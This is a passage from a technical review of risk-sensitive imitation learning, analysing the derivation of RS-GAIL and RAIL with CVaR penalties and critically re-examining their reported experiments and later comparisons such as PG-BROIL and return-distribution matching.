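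S_λ(π,c) = E_π[C] + λ CVaR_α(C | π)

The problem becomes

min over π, max over c, max over λ ≥ 0: S_λ(π,c) − S_λ(π_E,c)

This is much stronger than the original goal. At λ = 0, the learner's mean cost must not exceed the expert's under any cost function. Applying this condition to both c and −c forces the two occupancy measures to be equal. For larger values of λ, the learner's CVaR must also not exceed the expert's under any cost function.

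Lazzati and Metelli restate the problem with an infinite penalty for a worse tail. Unlike the formula above, theirs also credits the learner for a better tail. They point out that the solution may need a policy with memory, although RS-GAIL searches only among Markovian policies.

### Fixing the weight before the policy

Next, Lacotte and colleagues move the maximisation over λ to the outside, so the opponent has to choose λ before seeing the policy. The opponent can do no better by moving first than by moving second, so this relaxation can lower the value of the problem but not raise it.

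The change can alter the solution even when the cost is known. Suppose there are three roads and α = 0.5. Road A costs 0 with probability 3/4 and 8 with probability 1/4. Road B always costs 3. The expert's road costs 1.7 or 3.5 with equal probability.

| Road | Mean | CVaR | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
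| Expert's | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.35 | 6.1 | 9.6 |

The expert's road solves the original problem because road A breaks the CVaR limit of 3.5, road B has a higher mean, and choosing between the roads at random does not help. But no value of λ gives the expert's road the lowest score. Road A scores lower when λ is below 1, road B scores lower when λ is above 1, and both score lower when λ = 1. The value of the problem falls from 0 to −0.1.

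Fixing λ in advance therefore assumes that the expert's attitude to risk has the form "mean plus λ times CVaR" for some λ. Lacotte and colleagues interpret their method as a choice among a finite number of such risk profiles.

The last step adds the entropy term and a cost regulariser ψ, for the same reasons as in GAIL. The RS-GAIL objective is

max over λ ≥ 0, min over π: L_λ(π,π_E) − βH(π)

L_λ(π,π_E) = max over c of [ S_λ(π,c) − S_λ(π_E,c) − ψ(c) ]

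RS-GAIL has no proven counterpart to Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2, because its derivation starts with the minimisation over policies. Their proof does not carry over directly, since it treats the objective as a convex function of the learner's occupancy measure, while CVaR also depends on how visits are grouped into runs.

### Sets of distorted occupancy measures

Combining the weights ζ(τ) from the dual form of CVaR with the mean's weight of 1 for every trajectory gives

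ξ(τ) = (1 + λζ(τ)) / (1 + λ)

which also averages 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, ξ lies between 0.67 and 4, so ordinary runs keep some influence while runs in the tail can count four times.

Let n_τ(s,a) be the discounted number of times that the trajectory τ visits the pair (s,a). Each choice of weights gives one distorted occupancy measure:

d_ξ(s,a) = E[ ξ(τ) n_τ(s,a) ]

Let 𝒟_π be the set of all the measures that a policy π can produce in this way. The set is convex, because averaging two allowed sets of weights gives another allowed set. The score is then

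S_λ(π,c) = (1 + λ) max over d in 𝒟_π of d·c

The measure that attains the maximum depends on the cost function, so describing a policy's risk under all cost functions takes the whole set.

A distorted measure need not be the occupancy measure of any policy in the real environment. In the motorway example, the costly event happens on 10% of trips. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, its frequency under the distorted measure is 40%, which no way of driving on that road could produce.

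These sets differ in the coin example from the section on unmatched risk. With α = λ = 0.5, the distorted visits to the costly action range from 0.67 to 1.33 for the policy that tosses once and repeats its choice, and from 0.83 to 1.17 for the policy that tosses again at the second step. The second range lies inside the first because that policy's visits vary less from run to run.

### Theorem 1

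Theorem 1 of Lacotte and colleagues removes the cost function from the loss. If ψ is convex, then

L_λ(π,π_E) = max over d in 𝒟_π, min over d′ in 𝒟_E of ψ\*((1 + λ)(d − d′))

where 𝒟_E is the expert's set and ψ\* is the convex conjugate from GAIL's derivation, the price-per-visit measure of mismatch. To prove it, write both scores as maxima over distorted measures. The expert's score has a minus sign, which turns its maximum into a minimum:

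L_λ = max over c, max over d, min over d′ of [ (1 + λ)(d − d′)·c − ψ(c) ]

We can swap the two maxima. For a fixed d, the expression is linear in d′ and, because ψ is convex, concave in c. The expert's set is convex and bounded, so by the minimax theorem we can move the maximum over c inside the minimum over d′. That inner maximum is ψ\*((1 + λ)(d − d′)) by definition, which completes the proof.

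The loss depends on the distance, measured by ψ\*, between the learner's most extreme distorted measure and the closest one the expert can produce. If costs must lie between −1 and 1, ψ\* is the sum of absolute differences in visits. Suppose the expert tosses two coins and the learner only one. The learner's extreme measure has 1.33 visits to the costly action and 0.67 to the free one, and the expert's nearest has 1.17 and 0.83. The absolute differences sum to 0.33, and multiplying by 1 + λ gives a loss of 0.5.

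Scoring the two policies directly gives the same answer. The worst allowed cost function assigns 1 to the costly action and −1 to the free one. Both policies then have a mean cost of 0, but the CVaR is 2 for the learner and 1 for the expert, so λ times the difference in CVaR is 0.5.

At λ = 0, every trajectory has weight 1, and each set contains only the ordinary occupancy measure. The loss is then ψ\*(d_π − d_E), and subtracting βH(π) gives the objective of Proposition 3.2, so GAIL is RS-GAIL with λ = 0.

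### The Jensen-Shannon version

To obtain a classifier, Lacotte and colleagues adapt GAIL's regulariser. For negative costs it is

ψ(c) = S_λ(π_E, h(c)) − S_λ(π_E, c), where h(x) = −log(1 − eˣ)

and otherwise it is infinite. Here h(c) means that h is applied to the cost of every state-action pair. At λ = 0 the score is just the expected cost, so ψ(c) is the sum of d_E(s,a)[−c − log(1 − eᶜ)] over all pairs, which is GAIL's regulariser.

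In a lemma in the appendix, Lacotte and colleagues state that this function is convex, but in the proof they call it a difference of convex functions. In the version published in 2019, they use the second description in the main text too. A difference of convex functions need not be convex, and a small example shows that this one generally is not. In the example, there is a single step, the expert chooses between two actions with equal probability, and α = λ = 0.5.

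| Cost of the first action | Cost of the second action | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 2.98 |
| −1 | −3 | 2.98 |
| −2 | −2 | 3.22 |

The cost function in the last row is the average of the other two. A convex function could not be higher at that average than at both of the others. Convexity fails because of the term −S_λ(π_E,c). At λ = 0 this term is linear in the costs, which preserves convexity, but CVaR makes it concave.

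Theorem 1 therefore does not cover this regulariser. Theorem 2, which gives the training objective, does not need it to. When ψ is inserted into the loss, the two copies of S_λ(π_E,c) cancel:

L_λ(π,π_E) = max over c < 0 of [ S_λ(π,c) − S_λ(π_E,h(c)) ]

Substituting D = eᶜ, as in GAIL, turns c into log D and h(c) into −log(1 − D):

L_λ(π,π_E) = max over D of [ S_λ(π, log D) − S_λ(π_E, −log(1 − D)) ]

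This is Theorem 2. The steps are a cancellation and a change of variable, so the theorem stands whether or not ψ is convex.

The interpretation as a divergence also survives. Writing the scores as maxima over distorted measures gives

max over D, max over d, min over d′ of (1 + λ) [ d·log D + d′·log(1 − D) ]

For a fixed d, this is concave in D and linear in d′, so the minimax theorem applies again, this time because of the logarithms. The best discriminator for a given pair of measures is d/(d + d′), and inserting it gives

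L_λ(π,π_E) = (1 + λ) [ max over d in 𝒟_π, min over d′ in 𝒟_E of JS(d,d′) − 2 log 2/(1 − γ) ]

The paper's statement of the result leaves out the constant at the end, which makes no difference when λ is fixed but does affect the outer maximisation over λ. In Theorem 2's formula, λ multiplies the CVaR of a sum of negative numbers minus the CVaR of a sum of positive ones. That difference is never positive, so raising λ can only lower the objective, for any policy and any discriminator. Taken literally, the maximisation would always return λ = 0, which is plain GAIL. In the coin example, whose runs have two undiscounted steps, a learner with zero divergence has a loss of −2.77 at λ = 0 and −4.16 at λ = 0.5.

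This happens because the regulariser depends on λ, so the penalty on costs grows with the weight on risk. The algorithm fixes λ in advance, which is necessary for the tail to have any effect.

### The Wasserstein version

The other version keeps the earlier Wasserstein regulariser, which allows only cost functions whose slope is at most 1. An average of two such functions also has a slope of at most 1, so this regulariser is convex and Theorem 1 applies directly:

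L_λ(π,π_E) = (1 + λ) max over d in 𝒟_π, min over d′ in 𝒟_E of W(d,d′)

where W is the Wasserstein distance. For training, the loss has the form

L_λ(π,π_E) = max over c with slope at most 1 of [ S_λ(π,c) − S_λ(π_E,c) ]

Both policies now have the same cost function, and the regulariser does not depend on λ, so the objection to maximising over λ does not apply. If the expert tosses two coins, the learner tosses one, and the distance between the two actions is 1, the loss at α = λ = 0.5 is 0.25, which is λ times the difference of 0.5 between their CVaRs.

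This version directly penalizes the gap that, by Theorem 3, can remain under ordinary Wasserstein matching. It also requires runs of a fixed length, which Lacotte and colleagues assume. If lengths varied, two measures could have different total numbers of visits. Adding a constant to every cost, which does not change the slope, could then make the loss arbitrarily large.

### The algorithm

For a chosen α and λ, each round of training runs as follows:

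1. Run the current policy and record N trajectories.
2. Compute a total for every trajectory. In the Jensen-Shannon version, this is the discounted sum of log D for the learner's trajectories and of −log(1 − D) for the expert's.
3. Estimate the value at risk of each group of totals, which marks where its tail begins.
4. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step that increases the loss.
5. Adjust the policy by one TRPO step that decreases S_λ(π, log D) − βH(π), using the updated discriminator.

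The Wasserstein version replaces both totals with the discounted sum of c and trains a network for c with a limited slope.

In step 4, the learner's trajectories have the same weights as in RAIL with the corrected gradient, 1 outside the tail and 1 + λ/α inside it. RS-GAIL also applies these weights to the expert's recordings. The expert's tail consists of the recordings that the discriminator most strongly attributes to the learner, and their extra weight lowers the discriminator's output on them. If the expert sometimes brakes hard and the discriminator starts to attribute hard braking to the learner, this correction lowers the penalty for hard braking again. In RAIL, the only such correction comes from the ordinary weight of each recording.

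The policy step requires only the learner's trajectories. Its gradient is the ordinary one plus λ times the CVaR gradient already derived for RAIL. The appendix formula for the Wasserstein version contains only the tail part, although the objective also includes the mean.

In the Jensen-Shannon version, the two tails can contain different kinds of runs, because log D and −log(1 − D) add up differently. Consider two runs of two steps, without discounting:

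| Outputs of D | Sum of log D | Sum of −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | −4.62 | 4.62 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | −1.39 | 1.39 |

The run with one glaring step is worse than the other by the expert's measure but better by the learner's. No single step can raise the sum of log D, but a step that looks very much like the expert's can lower it a lot. A run that is expert-like except for one accident may therefore fall outside the learner's tail. RAIL has the same weakness when it uses log D. The Wasserstein version of RS-GAIL avoids the inconsistency because it ranks the expert's and learner's runs with the same cost.

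Lacotte and colleagues choose λ by grid search, training with several values and comparing the results. As with RAIL, comparing them by their real failures requires the true cost or a way to recognise a failure. The Jensen-Shannon loss cannot replace these because it favours λ = 0. Someone who knows the expert's attitude to risk could set λ directly.

### What a loss of zero means

Both versions measure a mismatch that is zero only when two measures are equal. Leaving out the constant in the Jensen-Shannon version, the loss is therefore zero exactly when every distorted measure of the learner is also one of the expert's:

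𝒟_π ⊆ 𝒟_E

Equivalently, the learner's score S_λ is no higher than the expert's under any cost function. This condition is one-sided, although Lacotte and colleagues describe their method as matching two sets of occupancy measures. It penalises a learner for distorted measures that the expert cannot produce, but not for lacking those that only the expert can produce.

Suppose the expert tosses one coin and repeats its choice. The expert's policy has a loss of zero, and so does a learner that tosses two coins, because its range of distorted visits lies inside the expert's. Yet their CVaRs differ: when the costly action has a cost of 1, the expert's is 2 and the learner's is 1.5. If the expert tosses two coins and the learner tosses one, the learner's range extends beyond the expert's and the loss is positive. This asymmetry suits the stated goal of doing at least as well as the expert, but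 someone who wants a faithful model of a reckless driver may get one that is more cautious than the driver.

With λ fixed, even the averages can differ. Suppose the learner takes the costly action with probability p at each step, independently. At α = λ = 0.5, its range stays inside that of the one-toss expert for any p between about 0.42 and 0.58. At p ≈ 0.58, the learner's expected cost is 1.16 and the expert's is 1, while the learner's CVaR is 1.68 and the expert's is 2. The learner's lower CVaR offsets its higher expected cost, so both policies have a score of 2.

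The original goal would rule out this learner, since the expert meets the same limit on CVaR at a lower mean. The worst-case problem before the change of order would also rule it out, because the opponent could respond with λ = 0 and expose the difference in means. In this example, the entropy term restores the right average by favouring p = 0.5, but only because the expert happens to choose both actions equally often.

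An expert that uses memory to even out its costs poses a different problem. If it always takes each action once, its set has a single member, with one visit to each action. The two-toss learner matches this average, but its visits vary from run to run, so its loss is positive. A memoryless learner that always took the same action would have no variation, but its average would be wrong. No learner that uses the same memoryless rule at both steps can reach zero loss here, which is the limitation that Lazzati and Metelli describe.

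### RAIL and RS-GAIL side by side

To compare the two methods, Lacotte and colleagues rewrite RAIL in terms of distorted measures. Their version of its loss, before the entropy term, is

(1 + λ) max over d in 𝒟_π of JS(d,d_E)

up to a constant. The learner's reweighted visits face the expert's ordinary visits, with no minimum over the expert's set. A loss of zero therefore requires every distorted measure of the learner to equal d_E, which is possible only if reweighting its runs never changes the visits. The expert itself usually fails this test.

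The table gives both losses in the coin example, with α = λ = 0.5 and the constants removed. "Alternating" is the expert that always takes each action once.

| Expert | Learner | RS-GAIL | RAIL as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss | One toss | 0 | 0.086 |
| One toss | Two tosses | 0 | 0.021 |
| Two tosses | One toss | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Alternating | Two tosses | 0.021 | 0.021 |

In the first two rows, RAIL gives the less variable learner a lower loss than an exact copy of the expert. A given learner has the same RAIL loss whichever of the three experts supplied the recordings, because all three have the same ordinary occupancy measure. The two methods agree in the last row because that expert's set contains only that measure.

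However, the rewritten loss is not quite the one that Santara and colleagues proposed. With log D as the cost, their equation 9 amounts to

max over D of [ S_λ(π, log D) + d_E·log(1 − D) ]

while the rewriting corresponds to

max over D of [ S_λ(π, log D) + (1 + λ) d_E·log(1 − D) ]

The original gives the expert's recordings a weight of 1, while the rewriting gives them 1 + λ. In the original, the learner's side therefore has more total weight than the expert's, as if the discriminator had received more samples from the learner. Even when the learner's reweighted visits equal the expert's, the best discriminator outputs (1 + λ)/(2 + λ) instead of one half. For λ = 0.5, the output is 0.6.

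The original loss is therefore an asymmetric variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is still lowest when the two measures are equal, so the change in weight has little effect on which policies get a lower loss under RAIL. In the coin example with the one-toss expert, the original loss exceeds its lowest possible value by 0.069 for the expert's own policy and by 0.017 for the two-toss learner. In the one-state example, at λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the original and rewritten losses are lowest at the same probability of the first action, about 0.90.

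The criticism that RAIL ignores the expert's risk therefore holds for the original objective as well.

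## What the risk-sensitive experiments show

RAIL and RS-GAIL both rank trajectories by the discriminator's cost during training, so only experiments can show whether they also improve the tail of the true cost. Nearly all the evidence comes from the papers that introduced the two methods. Both papers define cost as reward with the sign reversed, so most totals are negative and lower is better.

### RAIL on five simulated tasks

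Santara and colleagues compared RAIL with GAIL on five tasks from the 2016 benchmark. They used Ho and Ermon's published trained policies as experts and gave both methods the same number of demonstrations and training rounds. After training, they ran each policy 50 times and scored the runs with the true cost, so each CVaR at α = 0.1 is an average over about five runs.

| Task | Expert's CVaR | GAIL's CVaR | RAIL's CVaR |
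|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

RAIL had lower tail risk than GAIL on every task. It also had lower tail risk than the expert on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, though only by about 1% on Humanoid. On Walker, GAIL's tail risk was already lower than the expert's.

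A few runs can produce differences of this size. On Hopper, the value at risk is almost the same for the expert (−3,755) and RAIL (−3,746), so they differ mainly inside the tail. Suppose three of the expert's five tail runs had a cost of −3,755, and the robot fell early in the other two, which had a cost of −1,055 each. The CVaR would then be −2,675, as in the table. Two falls in 50 runs could therefore explain the expert's entire disadvantage.

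The tables have no error bars, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Repeats would have helped, because the mean cost varied so much between rounds that Santara and colleagues smoothed their learning curves over 21 rounds. A policy from a slightly earlier or later round might have had a very different tail. RAIL also had an extra setting to tune, λ, which they chose separately for each task.

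The RAIL paper summarises its results as a "gain in reliability", the improvement in CVaR from GAIL to RAIL as a percentage of the expert's CVaR. The gain ranges from 21.6% on HalfCheetah to 89.0% on Hopper. Dividing by the expert's CVaR can mislead when comparing tasks. Walker's gain is 25.1%, higher than HalfCheetah's, although its CVaR improved by only 581, compared with 725 on HalfCheetah.

The tables also omit mean costs. In the learning curves, RAIL's mean converged about as fast as GAIL's, and Santara and colleagues state in the two-page version that the mean did not get worse. On Reacher, a histogram of 250 GAIL runs showed no heavy tail, yet RAIL still improved the CVaR. Their explanation is that the CVaR of a normal distribution is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so penalising it improves both. But if the mean also improved, a better CVaR does not show that RAIL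 specifically made rare failures less common.

### The disagreement over GAIL's tails

GAIL's poor tails in these tests are hard to reconcile with Ho and Ermon's 2016 results. With 25 demonstrations, their Hopper policy had a mean score of 3,561 and a standard deviation of 3 over 50 runs. No run can therefore have been more than about 22 points from the mean, so the robot cannot have fallen early in any of them. The GAIL policy in the RAIL paper was trained on the same number of demonstrations, but its worst five runs averaged only 1,348.

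The same comparison can be made for the other robots. At α = 0.1, CVaR cannot exceed the mean cost plus three standard deviations, so the 2016 figures give an upper limit on CVaR. The table compares this limit with the CVaR reported in the RAIL paper.

| Task | Expert, 2016 limit | Expert, RAIL paper | GAIL, 2016 limit | GAIL, RAIL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −4,146 | −3,357 | −4,554 | −2,221 |
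| Hopper | −3,019 | −2,675 | −3,552 | −1,348 |
| Walker | −4,180 | −2,311 | −6,068 | −3,359 |
| Humanoid | −4,323 | −4,591 | −10,178 | −1,299 |

For GAIL, the later CVaR is worse than the limit on all four robots. Bad luck in training could explain some of this, since the 2016 scores for these robots come from one trained policy each. But the experts' CVaR is also worse than the limit on three robots, although both papers used the same expert policies. On Hopper and Walker, a few extra falls might be enough to explain that. On HalfCheetah, the expert's whole tail is about 1,000 worse than the 2016 average of −4,463, which had a standard deviation of only 106. The expert's value at risk (−3,432) is close to its CVaR, so rare disasters don't explain the gap. This suggests that the simulation or the scoring differed in some way between the two papers. That would affect all the agents, so RAIL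 may still have been better than GAIL under the later conditions.

Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code as Santara and colleagues but did not see tails as poor. They did not find this surprising, because the simulated robots are deterministic and the policy is the only source of randomness. Their tables cover only tasks with added noise, not the original versions.

A policy that chooses actions at random can still fall occasionally in a deterministic simulator, so heavy tails remain possible. In Ho and Ermon's results for Humanoid, GAIL's standard deviation was 1,324 with 80 demonstrations, 1,255 with 160 and 61 with 240. GAIL can therefore produce policies whose performance varies widely on these robots, particularly from fewer demonstrations. But with as many demonstrations as Santara and colleagues used, the 2016 GAIL policies varied less than their experts on all four robots.

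### Adding noise to the tasks

To make risk matter, Lacotte and colleagues added noise to four tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. They left pushes to the right unchanged, but with probability 0.2 they multiplied the force of a push to the left by a random whole number from 0 to 8. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a pendulum by choosing one of five torques. With probability 0.2, they increased the torque by a random factor between 1 and 4. An agent can limit this risk by choosing small torques. The experts on these two tasks learned with a method that optimises CVaR.

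On Hopper and Walker, Lacotte and colleagues added noise to the cost instead of the motion, and based it on the expert's own visits:

1. Train an expert on the original task, without noise.
2. Record 500 of its trajectories and sort their state-action pairs into 15 clusters of similar pairs.
3. Let w be the share of the expert's pairs in each cluster.
4. For any new state-action pair, find the most similar recorded pair and use the w of its cluster.
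5. Multiply the original cost by a random factor that tends to be larger when w is small.

On Hopper, the noisy cost is

|Z| c(s,a) / (0.2 + √w)

where Z is a standard normal random number cut off at −10 and 10. Walker uses a similar formula. The idea was that regions the expert rarely visits should be the ones it considers risky. Lacotte and colleagues fixed the constants before running any imitation algorithm, so they did not tune the noise to favour their own method.

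However, when costs are negative, as they mostly are on these robots, the formula unintentionally makes them lower in clusters the expert rarely visits. A step with an original cost of −3 has an average noisy cost of −3.4 in a cluster with a quarter of the expert's visits and −8.0 in a cluster with 1% of them. The cost varies more in the rare cluster, but it is also lower for any given Z, so a risk-sensitive agent would prefer that cluster, other things being equal. This may be why the best RAIL and RS-GAIL policies on Hopper had a better value at risk than the expert, −6,268 and −6,355 compared with −6,129.

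The noise on these two robots also cannot affect what an imitation learner learns from its data, because the learner never receives the true cost and the robot moves exactly as before. The noise changes only the final scores. On CartPole and Pendulum, the noise changes the motion, and therefore both the demonstrations and the learner's practice runs.

*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning (2021)* also adds randomness to the rewards of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker because the tasks are deterministic. On HalfCheetah, for example, it penalises high speed at random to represent the rare event of the robot breaking. Because the method learns from rewards, these penalties can lead the agent to avoid running too fast.

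### RS-GAIL, RAIL and GAIL compared

All three methods had 100 demonstrations and collected 100 trajectories per round, so at α = 0.3 the expert's tail contained 30 demonstrations. Lacotte and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds. After the main training, they continued for another 100 rounds and tested the policy from each round on 300 runs. The tail contained 90 of these runs, which makes the estimate much more reliable than one from five runs.

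The table gives the combined score, which is the mean plus λ times the CVaR, with 95% confidence intervals. Lower scores are better. The weight λ is 0.5 on the first two tasks and 0.05 on the robots.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −479 | −350 ± 31 | −398 ± 11 | −425 ± 11 |
| Pendulum | 362 | 1,656 ± 63 | 1,973 ± 106 | 1,616 ± 109 |
| Hopper | −6,375 | −5,673 ± 202 | −5,895 ± 231 | −5,882 ± 209 |
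| Walker | −7,973 | −6,809 ± 269 | −7,194 ± 251 | −7,226 ± 239 |

RS-GAIL had its clearest success on CartPole, where its interval does not overlap with RAIL's or GAIL's. Its CVaR was −208, compared with −163 for RAIL and −109 for GAIL. But the expert's CVaR was −294, so RS-GAIL did not meet its goal of a tail at least as good as the expert's.

On Pendulum, all the learners did badly. Random actions score 2,296, and RS-GAIL covered only about 35% of the distance from the random score to the expert's, GAIL 33% and RAIL 17%. Lacotte and colleagues expect that more training and tuning would close the gap. RAIL's score does not match its components, since a mean of 1,150 plus half of a CVaR of 1,527 is 1,914. RAIL ranks last with either score.

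On Hopper, RAIL is marginally ahead on the combined score, which the paper calls the main target. According to the paper's summary, RS-GAIL performed best on the risk-sensitive criteria, but this holds only for value at risk and CVaR. RS-GAIL had the better CVaR (−5,202 against −5,141), but with λ at 0.05 this is outweighed by RAIL's slightly better mean (−5,638 against −5,622). All these differences are far smaller than the uncertainty. On Walker, RS-GAIL's small lead over RAIL is well within the uncertainty.

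Subtracting the mean from the CVaR in the same experiments is another way to check whether GAIL has heavy tails, because it shows how much worse the tail is than an average run.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 39 | 187 | 152 | 111 |
| Pendulum | 239 | 588 | 377 | 511 |
| Hopper | 506 | 515 | 497 | 420 |
| Walker | 1,211 | 1,201 | 882 | 810 |

On Hopper and Walker, GAIL's gap is almost the same as the expert's, and its CVaR is worse because its runs are worse on average. On CartPole, where the environment is random, GAIL's gap is nearly five times the expert's, and RS-GAIL removes about half of the excess. These results therefore show disproportionately bad tails for GAIL on the two tasks with random motion, but not on the robots. Because the CVaR averages the worst 30% of runs, it could still hide differences in the very worst ones.

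On Walker, both risk-sensitive methods had a smaller gap than the expert. RAIL's CVaR was −6,012 and RS-GAIL's was −6,111, both clearly better than GAIL's −5,341, so a tail penalty can help even when GAIL's tail is not unusually heavy.

The choice of policy update also mattered. On CartPole and Pendulum, RAIL and the Jensen-Shannon version of RS-GAIL did as well with a simple policy gradient as with an extension of TRPO. On the robots, only the TRPO extension gave good results, which Lacotte and colleagues attribute to the high variance of the simple gradient.

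### The last hundred policies and the best ten

The scores above are averages over the last 100 policies of each training run, so they show how well a method does when training stops at an arbitrary point. Lacotte and colleagues also report averages over the best ten of those policies:

| Task | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −451 ± 6 | −434 ± 21 | −465 ± 6 |
| Pendulum | 1,362 ± 68 | 1,629 ± 188 | 1,023 ± 138 |
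| Hopper | −6,011 ± 156 | −6,340 ± 64 | −6,325 ± 55 |
| Walker | −7,527 ± 230 | −7,714 ± 72 | −7,953 ± 70 |

By this measure, RS-GAIL is clearly better than GAIL on all four tasks and better than RAIL on all but Hopper. Lacotte and colleagues therefore call its advantage statistically significant for the best ten policies. They expect more seeds would make it significant for the last 100 as well.

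Picking the best policies favours methods whose scores vary more between policies. Suppose two methods have the same average score, but the standard deviation between policies is 100 for one and 10 for the other. If the scores are normally distributed, the best tenth of policies will average about 175 above the overall mean for the first method and 18 above it for the second. On CartPole, counting only the best ten policies improves GAIL's score by 101 and RAIL's by 36, which puts GAIL ahead of RAIL.

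The best-ten scores show what each method can reach when every policy can be tested against the true cost. Lacotte and colleagues picked a different ten for each criterion, so the policies with the best means may not be the ones with the best tails. A user who has only demonstrations cannot select policies this way, so the average over the last 100 is the better guide. By that average, RS-GAIL's advantage over both other methods is clear only on CartPole.

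### The Wasserstein version

The Wasserstein version of RS-GAIL has the firmer theoretical basis, but Lacotte and colleagues report results for it only on CartPole. They compared it with a version of GAIL that also uses the Wasserstein distance:

| Measure | Expert | Wasserstein GAIL | Wasserstein RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score, last 100 policies | −479 | −290 ± 14 | −312 ± 12 |
| Combined score, best ten policies | −479 | −314 ± 9 | −384 ± 10 |
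| CVaR, last 100 policies | −294 | −30 ± 14 | −59 ± 27 |

The tail term seems to have helped, although the intervals for the last 100 policies overlap. But both methods did worse than ordinary GAIL, which scored −350. Their tails were closer to that of random actions (CVaR −2) than to the expert's.

Lacotte and colleagues suspect that the networks were too small. They limited the slope of the cost function by clipping every network weight to between −0.05 and 0.05, so a small network can represent few functions. In the published version, they leave tests on more complex problems with larger networks to future work. They report no results with a gradient penalty, which would avoid the clipping. The weak scores may therefore be due more to this implementation than to the Wasserstein objective.

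### Later tests and applications

Apart from the tests by Lacotte and colleagues, the only published comparison that includes RAIL appears to be in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021). Its method, PG-BROIL, uses many reward functions that could explain human preferences between demonstrations, and trains a policy to do well both on average and under the least favourable of them. PG-BROIL's CVaR therefore covers uncertainty about the reward, whereas RAIL's covers variation between runs.

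In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border region. PG-BROIL learned from three pairs of human demonstrations, each with a stated preference for one of the two. GAIL, RAIL and behavioural cloning received only the better demonstration from each pair. The table gives averages per 100-step run over ten seeds, with standard deviations.

| Method | Pieces collected | Steps in the grey region |
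|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

RAIL spent somewhat less time in the grey region than GAIL but collected half as much rubbish. A second test used a reaching arm with new goal positions and a region of uncertain value that no demonstration had entered. RAIL and GAIL were almost equal. RAIL spent 2.1 steps in the uncertain region and 4.6 at the target, while GAIL spent 2.3 and 5.1. PG-BROIL spent 102 steps at the target.

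*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* attributes RAIL's poor results to its reliance on a single reward, the discriminator's. If that reward is wrong, avoiding its worst outcomes does not help. The comparison with PG-BROIL is uneven because PG-BROIL also had the preferences and a short list of relevant features, such as whether the robot was in the grey region. Three demonstrations are also very few for RAIL, whose original experiments used at least 18. The comparison between RAIL and GAIL is fairer and shows no clear benefit from the tail penalty.

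No replication of the RAIL or RS-GAIL results appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, and neither method appears to have been applied to physical robots or vehicles, although Santara and colleagues planned to test RAIL on real robots. Recent work mainly cites the methods as background. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites RS-GAIL, and Lazzati and Metelli, who criticise both methods on theoretical grounds, used standard imitation algorithms as the main comparison in their simulations.

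Two driving methods are also called RAIL but do not use CVaR to penalise the tail. *Parallelized and Randomized Adversarial Imitation Learning for Safety-Critical Self-Driving Vehicles (2021)* replaces gradient-based policy training with a random search to save computation. The other, "reward augmented imitation learning" in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior (2019)*, adds explicit penalties for undesirable driving to a version of GAIL for several cars. Its simulated drivers had fewer collisions, left the road less and braked hard less often than drivers trained without the penalties. Someone must specify the undesirable events in advance, but the method does not have to rely on the discriminator to recognise them.

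## Copying or inferring the whole return distribution

RAIL and RS-GAIL both describe risk with one number, the CVaR at a level α that the user picks. Lazzati and Metelli object that this number captures only a small part of how the expert deals with risk. For example, the earlier ten drives, with costs of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 7 and 15, have the same mean and the same CVaR at α = 0.1 as nine drives at about 2.8 and one at 15, but the second set has no drive near 7. They also object that both methods train Markovian policies, which cannot copy an expert whose actions depend on what happened earlier.

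One way to go further is to copy the expert's whole distribution of total cost. The other is to infer the expert's costs and attitude to risk from the recordings.

### Matching the distribution of total cost

Lazzati and Metelli state the goal as

minimise over π: W(C_π, C_E)

where C_π and C_E are the total costs of a run under the learner's policy and the expert's, and W is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions. They call this return distribution matching. They assume a finite number of states and actions, runs of T steps without discounting, and costs between 0 and 1 per step. In most of their work they also assume that the learner knows the cost function, which GAIL does not require.

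If the distance between the two return distributions is ε, their means differ by at most ε and their variances by at most 4Tε, and the gap in CVaR is limited too. The limit on the CVaR gap holds at every level α, so nobody has to choose α in advance.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the distance used to compare return distributions. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, treats totals of 2 and 2.001 as different outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli construct a cost function that gives every trajectory a different total. Matching the probability of each total then requires matching the probability of each trajectory, which includes reproducing how actions depend on the entire past. They prove that in some problems of this kind, (|S| − 1)ᵀ⁻¹ − 1 demonstrations still leave an expected total variation distance of at least 0.18, even if the learner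 knows the environment and the costs. With 11 states and 10 steps, that is about a billion demonstrations. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because confusing two nearly equal totals barely increases it.

### Policies that track their running cost

In the earlier traffic example, every Markovian policy is at least 0.5 away from the expert's distribution. If the policy also takes the accumulated cost as an input, the learner can reduce this distance to zero by copying the expert's rule, which is to take the free road if the accumulated cost at the junction is 1 and the costly road if it is 0.

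This works for any expert. Let Kₜ be the cost gathered before step t. The learner copies how often the expert takes each action in a given state after gathering a given cost:

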